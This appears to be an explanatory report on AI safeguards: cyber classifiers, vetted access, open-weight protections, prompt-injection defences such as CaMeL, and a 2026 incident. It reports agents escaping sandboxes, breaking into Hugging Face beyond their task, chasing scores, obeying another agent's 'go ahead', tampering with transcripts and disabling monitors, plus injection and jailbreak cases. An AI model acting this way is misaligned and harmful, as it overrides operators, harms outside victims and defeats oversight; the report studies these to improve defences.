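Cybersecurity is harder to filter than weapons chemistry because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

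- **Prohibited:** for example, developing ransomware or sabotaging a power station.
- **High-risk dual use:** for example, breaking into a system during an authorised test.
- **Low-risk dual use:** for example, finding flaws that other widely available tools can already find.
- **Benign:** for example, fixing a known flaw or analysing logs.

Fable 5 is meant to block the first two groups. It also blocks much of the third and occasionally some of the fourth as a "safety margin", so that someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only material that Anthropic considers unlikely to cause harm. A wider margin blocks more harmful requests but inconveniences more innocent users.

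At launch, the classifiers switched to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, compared with 0.05% of requests in the earlier test. The figures are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers cover far more subjects.

The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic initially blocked almost every question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and new training data cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in August. Users could then ask Fable 5 about symptoms or laboratory results, but professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model.

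Before the launch, a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining universal jailbreak so slow and expensive that it can be detected before anyone uses it widely.

### Watching accounts over time

Someone might prepare an attack over 50 conversations, making requests that are each reasonable by themselves and show their purpose only as a sequence. A filter that checks each conversation separately can't detect this, but account monitoring looks for such sequences. It also looks for signs of distillation.

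Developers need records of how their models are used to monitor for misuse. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on models of that class, including traffic from business customers and through other companies' platforms. It said it would log every time a person viewed the data, delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not use it to train models. These commitments limit the harm to privacy, but misuse spread over several months could still escape notice.

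Monitoring can also help customers. When staff examine flagged conversations, they find requests that the filter should have allowed, and engineers can use these to retrain the filter.

### Access for people who can prove who they are

Filters that block dangerous work also block people who do that work professionally. Vetted access bases trust on an application that staff can check, rather than on what a user claims in a conversation.

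In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of access for security professionals with three:

| Tier | Work allowed | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
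| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access needs much more, including background checks and controls on its devices and networks. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together.

The programme accepts several kinds of evidence, which helps small companies. A testing firm without an industry accreditation can instead show that it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers and has done recent work. But independent researchers cannot apply for either of the upper tiers, whatever evidence they have.

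Vetting cannot stop an approved employee who turns dishonest or an intruder who takes over an approved account. Anthropic therefore requires monitoring in most cases and restricts the digital keys that programs use to reach the model. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Approved companies also need separate permission to use the model in work for their own customers.

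The monitoring requirement conflicts with some cloud services' privacy promises. On one Google Cloud service, customers must turn on data sharing with Anthropic to join. Amazon Bedrock customers must wait for a system that will let eligible organisations keep the records in infrastructure they control.

### Repair after a breach

Developers don't expect safeguards to stop every jailbreak, so they also need to repair the safeguards quickly when one gets through. Anthropic planned to do this within days or weeks under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Once a jailbreak is discovered, a language model writes many variations on it, and engineers train a classifier to block them. This works better against attacks similar to the original than against different ones.

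Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, produce code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

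Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. However, the new classifier also interrupted routine programming more often, and Anthropic said it would try to reduce these false alarms.

Anthropic argued that the breach was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same exploit. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is a reasonable way to judge severity, since a jailbreak adds little danger if it gives attackers something they already have.

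The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no common scale. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone obtain it?

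The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the level starts at 0 whatever the other answers are. For example, a jailbreak that let a model discover the serious software flaw Log4Shell in December 2021, when the flaw became public, would have been severe. Today every scanner can find it, so the scale has to change as public tools improve.

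### OpenAI's and Google's safeguards

OpenAI uses similar layers. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability on the company's own scale. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without human direction at every stage.

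Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop potentially unauthorised activity. It limited the most advanced security work to a group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that this group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

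OpenAI later released a specialised security model, which it says it trained to stay within the scope that researchers set (*GPT‑6 Cyber*). This is another form of trained refusal, which depends on who has authorised the work as well as on its subject. For biology, OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, after considering their biosafety and security controls.

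The two companies' filters differ in what the first stage looks for. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first stage of OpenAI's published design checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive subject such as biology, and if it is, a check that uses more compute follows. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm or a jailbreak. A subject filter is easier to build, but it also sends harmless biology conversations, such as students' homework questions, to the second stage.

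Google is helping to draft the severity scale. It offers its Gemini models as a service, so it can use filters and accounts to limit misuse, but it also publishes the weights of its Gemma models, which it cannot protect this way. Anthropic and OpenAI largely avoid this problem.

### When anyone can download the weights

The developer of an open-weight model can write a usage policy and train the model to refuse harmful requests, but cannot enforce filters, monitoring or fixes on other people's machines. Further training can also weaken the refusals.

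Researchers have tried to build protection into a model's weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated tampering during training. They repeatedly retrained a temporary copy of the model to restore dangerous knowledge, measured how well this worked, and adjusted the original so that the same tampering would achieve less. They reported that the protection survived hundreds of steps of retraining, but the model lost some general knowledge.

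*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) then tested this method and another, and found both less durable than their original tests had suggested. Small changes to the test could defeat them, and sometimes a different random starting point was enough. A defence of this kind has to survive every reasonable variation, because an attacker who has the weights can keep trying in private, with no account that could be banned.

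### "Deep Ignorance"

A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data. Running a large classifier on billions of words would have taken a lot of computing, so they used a two-stage filter here too, in which a list of terms picked out suspicious documents and a classifier examined only those. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

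The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data. Filtering greatly reduced what the models knew about the removed subjects but had little effect on their performance on unrelated tasks. The models also resisted retraining on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the protections added after training had withstood.

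The likely reason is that ordinary safety training mostly suppresses knowledge that remains in the weights, whereas a model trained on filtered data never learned it. Someone who wants to add that knowledge has to find the material and train the model on it.

That protection fails if the user supplies the missing information, because the filtered models could still use dangerous facts that appeared in the conversation. A model connected to a search engine might look them up itself. The tested models were also small by current standards. A much larger one might work out some of what the filter removed, and a state could retrain a model on far more than 300 million tokens.

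Filtering training data works better for removing specialised knowledge than for removing general skills. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful assistant, but removing a model's ability to find software flaws would probably also damage its ability to write good software, because the two skills are closely tied.

### Should developers release the weights?

Supporters of open release say critics should ask how much danger it adds to what already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this added danger the marginal risk. They found that research on several kinds of misuse had not properly compared open models with existing tools such as search engines. They also argue that openness supports innovation and independent research, and gives people outside a few companies the power to decide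 how a model should behave.

Downloadable models also have practical advantages. When Fable 5 was suspended, its customers lost access for more than two weeks because of a decision they had no part in, while a company with a downloaded model could have kept working. A hospital can also run a downloaded model on its own server without letting a developer keep its patients' letters for 30 days.

Opponents of open release emphasise that it is permanent. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that openness has brought large benefits but argue that for some very capable models the risks may outweigh them. They suggest other ways to get many of the same benefits, such as giving outside researchers special access or releasing a model in stages. Anthropic has a related worry that someone could use distillation to copy Fable 5's abilities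 into another model and release it without safeguards.

Both sides can cite Anthropic's 2026 tests after the Amazon report. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that could reproduce Fable 5's findings, and its developer, Moonshot AI, has published the weights of earlier Kimi K2 models. Supporters can argue that blocking such work in Fable 5 protects nobody if a freely available model can do it. Opponents can reply that each release permanently raises what every attacker can do, so a risk that looks small at each step may become large over time.

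Marginal risk is therefore a fair test for a model that is no better than those already available, and the case for releasing such a model is strong. The case is much weaker for the first model with a dangerous new ability, because nothing comparable is available and the developer can't correct a mistake after release.

A developer can at least test before release how dangerous an attacker might make the model. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the retrained model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the company's "High" level of risk. This result supported the decision to release the weights, though someone might later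 discover better retraining methods.

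## How are AI agents kept within their permissions?

Refusals and filters mainly control what a model tells people, but an agent also opens files, sends messages and runs programs, often over many steps with nobody watching. It can therefore do harm with permissions that its operator gave it for good reasons. This can happen when an outsider deceives the agent or when the agent exceeds its task on its own.

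### A hidden line in a CV

David C of the NCSC illustrates prompt injection with a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. The recruiter's software instructs the model to judge whether each CV meets the requirements, then adds the CV's text. One candidate's CV includes a line, invisible to human readers, that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model follows that line, a candidate who can't log in to the system has controlled its output.

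A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Developers can train it to give the operator's instructions priority, and they can also mark outside text as data or filter out suspicious phrases. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but none creates a firm boundary between instructions and data. David C distrusts any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and is particularly wary of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

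In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its greater ones. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that operators have to manage a risk that will remain. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate that risk.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

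A designer can start from the worst case by assuming that whoever wrote the text can directly use every tool available to the model. If the CV assistant can only return a score, the worst result of a hidden line is an undeserved interview. If the same model can also search the applicant database and send email, the same line could lead to a leak of every applicant's details.

Several controls reduce the possible damage:

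| Control | For the CV assistant | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | It can open CVs for one vacancy and has no access to email | It misuses a permission that it does need |
| Separate handling of untrusted text | The model that reads CVs has no tools | It returns a false score |
| Approval | A recruiter confirms each invitation | The recruiter confirms without reading |
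| Isolation | It runs on a machine that cannot reach the payroll system | The barrier has a flaw |
| Logs | The system records what it read and every tool it tried to use | The harm happens before anyone looks |

As with the hospital assistant, ordinary software has to enforce these limits. Logs should include failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an injection and the failures can reveal an attack before it succeeds.

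David C also quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A job candidate can't look up other applicants, so the assistant can't either while it reads that candidate's CV. The rule is easy to state and test, but its author acknowledged, according to The Record, that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". For example, an assistant that had just read a stranger's email could not check its owner's calendar to answer it.

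### CaMeL: planning without reading

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tries to keep more of those capabilities. It separates the model that plans the work from the model that reads untrusted text, an arrangement Willison had proposed earlier. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. If a recruiter asked it to score a folder of CVs and email back the best five, the steps would be:

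1. A planning model sees the request and a description of the tools, but no CVs. It writes a short program that opens each CV, gets a score, sorts the scores and emails the top five to the recruiter.
2. A second model reads each CV and returns a score. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each use of a tool, that software checks a security policy, such as a rule that details from CVs may go only to the hiring team.

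Hidden text in a CV can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never receives it. At most, it can influence which of the plan's existing branches the program follows. The policy check is still necessary because an attacker might change the data the plan uses without changing the plan itself, for example by supplying a different address for a message the agent was already going to send.

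However, CaMeL would not stop the candidate in David C's example. The model that reads the CV could still return a false score that puts the candidate in the top five. The design stops that small fraud from leading to a database leak, but the recruiter has to read the shortlisted CVs to catch the fraud.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection, and performed comparably on ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues add that CaMeL was much more secure than restricting the agent's tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's task after that text, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks.

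This design can't handle tasks in which the agent has to read something before anyone can know what to do. A human assistant could reasonably be asked to "read my manager's latest message and do what it asks", but the planning model would have to write the program without seeing the message. It could prepare branches for likely requests, such as booking a meeting or sending a file, but not for one that nobody anticipated. An agent that could add steps after reading the message would be more useful, but an attacker could exploit that ability.

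### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but companies increasingly use teams in which one agent delegates work to others. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a team can be insecure even if every agent in it uses CaMeL.

Researchers built a team with a coordinator, an agent that searched a database and an agent that sent messages. They planted an instruction in the database. When a user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, it also sent the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both followed their original plans, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it trusted an instruction that another agent had handled as untrusted text.

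Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives instructions and data separate channels between agents, so that the receiving agent's planning model never sees the untrusted text. They tested it on an extended version of AgentDojo with five language models:

| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The drop from 0.2% to zero may matter more than its size suggests, because an average over a benchmark's attacks is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who has studied the design and targets the handover between agents. The researchers also argue on theoretical grounds that almost any such team of agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

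Multi-CaMeL completed fewer legitimate tasks, though the loss tended to shrink as models improved and was modest with the strongest ones. The tests used no security policies, so they don't show how well policies would prevent leaks that occur even when the plan is unchanged, or how many legitimate tasks the policies would block.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

CaMeL protects an agent's plan from outsiders, but an agent can also form a harmful plan by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to isolate them from each other and the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report calls this the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents.

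The company's two accounts, the report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), show that the trouble began two months earlier:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal service that supplies software packages |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team sees some of this activity |
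| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the package service |
| 27 June | After a security alert, staff trace unusual activity to an ExploitGym run and find the agents' message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloads the service. OpenAI takes it offline and revokes their access |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents create a new message board and regain internet access |
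| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and a security alert starts an investigation |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the events, tells Hugging Face and announces its involvement |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or services.

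### What METR found

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models and is independent of the companies that make them. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work.

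They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly took part. Many had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not be exploited. They had found a way to produce the code that would prove success, but expected the scoring program to check how they had got it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how agents got the code, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

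Hugging Face and OpenAI put more emphasis on the search for answers. Better protection for the answers would have removed one reason to break in, but if METR is right, the agents would still have had another.

Agents also tampered with the records that investigators relied on. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, that an agent had disguised its actions. The cases it found were small tests, but METR could not rule out having missed more sophisticated tampering, which would be harder to detect.

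The investigation had other limits. METR could not query the main model involved, and it reviewed the enormous transcripts using AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. METR agreed the scope with OpenAI, which could remove non-public information, though METR said the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or repair plans, so most public evidence on those subjects comes from OpenAI.

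### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to four patterns: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting each other's goals. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

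One exchange resembles prompt injection. An agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face because it had no permission to attack an outside company. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes, and it treated this as authorisation, though neither agent had the authority to approve the attack. Other agents resisted the pressure to take part. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust such instructions, but a system could also accept approval only from an authorised person's account.

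OpenAI had removed several safeguards for the test. It had a good reason to remove some of them, since testers can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can be done without making an agent less capable. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most agents its staff used for programming, but not in this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

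OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in some tests when they had the instructions and supporting software it uses for ChatGPT. Both findings suggest that existing safeguards would have helped a lot. But OpenAI obtained them after the incident, when it had already used what it learned to improve its monitors, so an unfamiliar kind of failure might be harder to catch.

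The alert on 27 June is harder to attribute to missing technology, because staff had found the message board two weeks before the attack. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the message board's significance when they dealt with the outage in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

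OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible and locked away its weights. By late August, it required reasoning monitors for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and it was building more isolated sandboxes. The run continued on 27 June, but staff must now pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

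### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. The complaint says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

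The state is suing under a law against unfair business practices and under public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants the court to order the defendants to end the alleged practices, repay improperly obtained money, give up any resulting profits, and each pay $2,500 for every violation of the business law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000 in penalties. The court might count violations differently, but at that amount, the orders could matter much more to OpenAI than the fines.

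OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

The first point has some support. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, writes that Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported that models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations during the summer. But a problem that is common in an industry can still be foreseeable. The state's best evidence is probably OpenAI's own timeline, which shows that staff knew by 27 June that agents were communicating and working outside their intended limits. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

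### The ten federal practices

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices may also be useful to companies that deploy such agents.

The practices cover control incidents and near-misses. A control incident is a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls. A near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

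Under the agencies' definition, a control incident can occur without an outside victim. By that standard, OpenAI had one by 26 June at the latest, when agents gained administrator rights over an internal service. The agencies had not yet published the definition, but a similar internal rule might have led staff to treat the next day's alert as an emergency.

The table sets the ten practices beside what happened in July:

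| Stage | Practice | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Agents from separate runs could all write to the same service |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | On-call staff let the run continue after the June alert |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Nobody had turned on reasoning monitors for this evaluation |
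| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Agents tampered with some of their transcripts |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | OpenAI kept extensive records, though small parts were missing |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | A new message board appeared the day after evaluations resumed |
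| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July |
| Report | 9. Notify government | California alleges that OpenAI refused to give its investigators full details |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | OpenAI announced its role on 21 July and published its report in August |

### Would the practices have prevented the attack?

The technical controls in the first practice come closest to addressing the cause. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure and limits on communication between agents. On 19 July, agents in a new run regained administrator rights using material that earlier agents had left behind. If each run had started with its own clean copy of the package service, those agents would have found no leftover material there, and the message board could not have linked separate runs.

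The agencies also recommend restricting network access to an approved list and sending necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. That alone would probably not have been enough in OpenAI's case. Its network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but the package service had its own connection, and agents exploited flaws in the service to get out. Each exception that lets an agent do useful work therefore needs protection too. OpenAI similarly concluded that each security aim needs several independent controls because any one of them may fail.

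Clear instructions would have helped even less, because many agents in July recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway. The agencies want operators to tell agents the scope and limits of each task, which is still sensible, since an agent can't respect a limit it hasn't been given.

The agencies' practice on recovery may have offered the best chance to prevent the break-in. OpenAI had taken the compromised system offline and had two days before evaluations resumed. It fixed the flaws it knew about, but did not confirm that agents could no longer communicate or reach the internet. Johnson notes that the agencies also want executives to be told of the risks and then take part in decisions to restart. That could have brought the message board to the attention of leaders who did not understand its importance.

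### Voluntary practices and tired approvers

The ten practices are voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is working on its own technical practices, likewise says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements. The federal text may still influence companies that want to avoid a repeat of what happened in July, and NIST plans to update its general guidance on responding to cyber incidents. But a company under pressure to finish an evaluation can decide that a practice doesn't apply to it.

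Voluntary reporting is especially likely to break down, because a company that reveals a failure may give its critics and opponents in court new evidence. METR acknowledged that, while drafting its report, it had considered whether harsh findings might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. A duty to report would apply to secretive companies as well as open ones, so candour would be less of a competitive disadvantage, though reports could still be incomplete.

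Human approval has a different weakness, which is that reviewers may stop reading the requests. Suppose an agent asks for approval 400 times a day and one request in 4,000 is harmful. Reading each request for 30 seconds would take more than three hours a day, and the reviewer would see a harmful one about once every ten days. A reviewer who clicked "approve" without reading would save most of that time and almost always be right. The operator would still have a record showing that a person had approved every request.

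A large group of agents produces more work than people can read. Reading the 70,000 messages and files from July would take one person about 580 hours at 30 seconds each. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in tests. Those monitors also need protection. According to California's complaint, as reported by Boone, OpenAI disclosed the same month that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

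Operators can make approval more useful by asking for it less often. In the recruiter's office, the assistant could read and score CVs without approval, and software could block it from ever emailing strangers. The recruiter would then approve one list of invitations a day, with each candidate's CV attached, and would have time to notice a high score that the CV did not justify.

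## How can anyone tell whether the requirements are met?

An operator can limit what an AI system may do and still have no evidence that the limits work. The hospital assistant described earlier has a requirement that, while handling a letter, it can open only the record of the patient named in it. The hospital could look for evidence in seven ways:

| Kind of evidence | What someone does | What it can show | What it cannot show |
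|---|---|---|---|
| Control check | Confirms that the permission rule is switched on | The control exists | The control works under attack |
| Penetration test | Tries to break into the records system | At least one way in exists | No other way in exists |
| Red-teaming of the model | Writes letters meant to deceive the assistant | How the model responds to those letters | How it would respond to a new trick |
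| Bug bounty | Pays outsiders who report weaknesses | Weaknesses that staff missed | Much, if nobody reports anything, because few people may have looked |
| Outside audit | Reads logs and interviews staff | Whether staff followed the rules | Whether the rules were good enough |
| Conformity assessment | Compares the system with a standard | The system meets the standard | It can stop attackers the standard does not address |
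| Safety case | Writes out the argument that the system is safe | How the evidence fits together, and where it is missing | Anything the evidence does not support |

The cheapest checks should come first. The hospital doesn't need to hire a penetration tester to find out that the requirement isn't met if the permission rule is switched off.

The evidence also has to match the requirement. The requirement is about what the records system allows, and a tester can check this directly by using the assistant's account to request another patient's record. Red-teamers might find that the assistant almost never asks for the wrong record, but that wouldn't show whether the system would refuse the request.

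### Conformity assessment

TS 104 216, ETSI's guide to assessing systems against its standard, was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov.

Shared guidance matters because two assessors can read the same provision differently. Some provisions leave little room for disagreement. To check that a developer publishes correct hashes, for example, an assessor can download a component, compute its hash and compare it with the published one. Judging whether protection for model weights is "proportionate" is much harder. Without agreement on what evidence is sufficient, one assessor might accept a written policy while another asks for a penetration test.

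### Twelve defences that failed

Many published defences looked strong because their inventors tested them against weak attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and bypassed all of them. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks.

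The 12 defences used four approaches: extra instructions in the prompt, training on examples of attacks, separate filters, and hidden checks that an attacker is assumed not to know about. Two of the prompt defences let through as few as 1% of a standard set of fixed attacks, but both failed more than 95% of the time against attacks adapted to them. Adapted attacks also raised the failure rate of one of the trained models from 2% to 96%, and the most resistant filter failed 71% of the time.

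Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks is misleading because the defender can study the list. The defence may learn to recognise those attacks without getting better at stopping others. A real attacker sees what the defence blocks, changes the attack and tries again. Nasr and colleagues automated this process and also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of cases, one automated method succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. A developer that relies only on automated testing can therefore miss weaknesses that people would find.

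Newer models show a similar pattern. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests and found that both models resisted most attacks. They blocked almost all attacks that used fixed disguises, and adaptive attacks caused most of the remaining failures. Fixed tests can still quickly identify a badly protected model, but they no longer distinguish between well-protected ones.

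The 2025 results are a worst case in some respects. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and in some tests gave them the filter's confidence score, which a real service could hide. The results therefore show that attackers can break the defences, but are weaker evidence of how hard that would be for a particular criminal. CaMeL, the agent design that keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, was not among the 12 defences tested.

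### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to defeat a safeguard, and all of them fail. If each attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is no higher than about 1%. It might be zero, but it might also be close to 1%, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in another 500 attempts is

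1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

A useful shortcut is that after *n* failures and no successes, the highest plausible rate is about 3/*n*, as long as *n* is fairly large:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 500 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on the next 500 attempts being like the first 300. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the success rate can rise during the attack. Attack success rates against the same defences rose from 1% or 2% to more than 95% because the attacks changed between the two tests.

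The attempts may not be independent either. Testers who reword one trick 300 times learn a lot about that trick but little about any other. A successful attack is also rarely a single event, because someone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it or sell it until the developer repairs the safeguard.

A real service can defend itself by closing an attacker's account. If it did so after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker would need 25 accounts to make 500 attempts. Testers should therefore record how many alarms an attack sets off as well as whether it works.

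### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

Britain's AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts jailbroke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

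Seven hours is still only a working day for an expert, and AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The improvement was also uneven. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers defend more heavily than most subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of AISI's team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreak times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

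In data from a public competition, more capable models were not much harder to break. Models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. Davies attributes the progress mainly to developers' investment in safeguards, which would explain why the progress is concentrated in a few subjects and companies.

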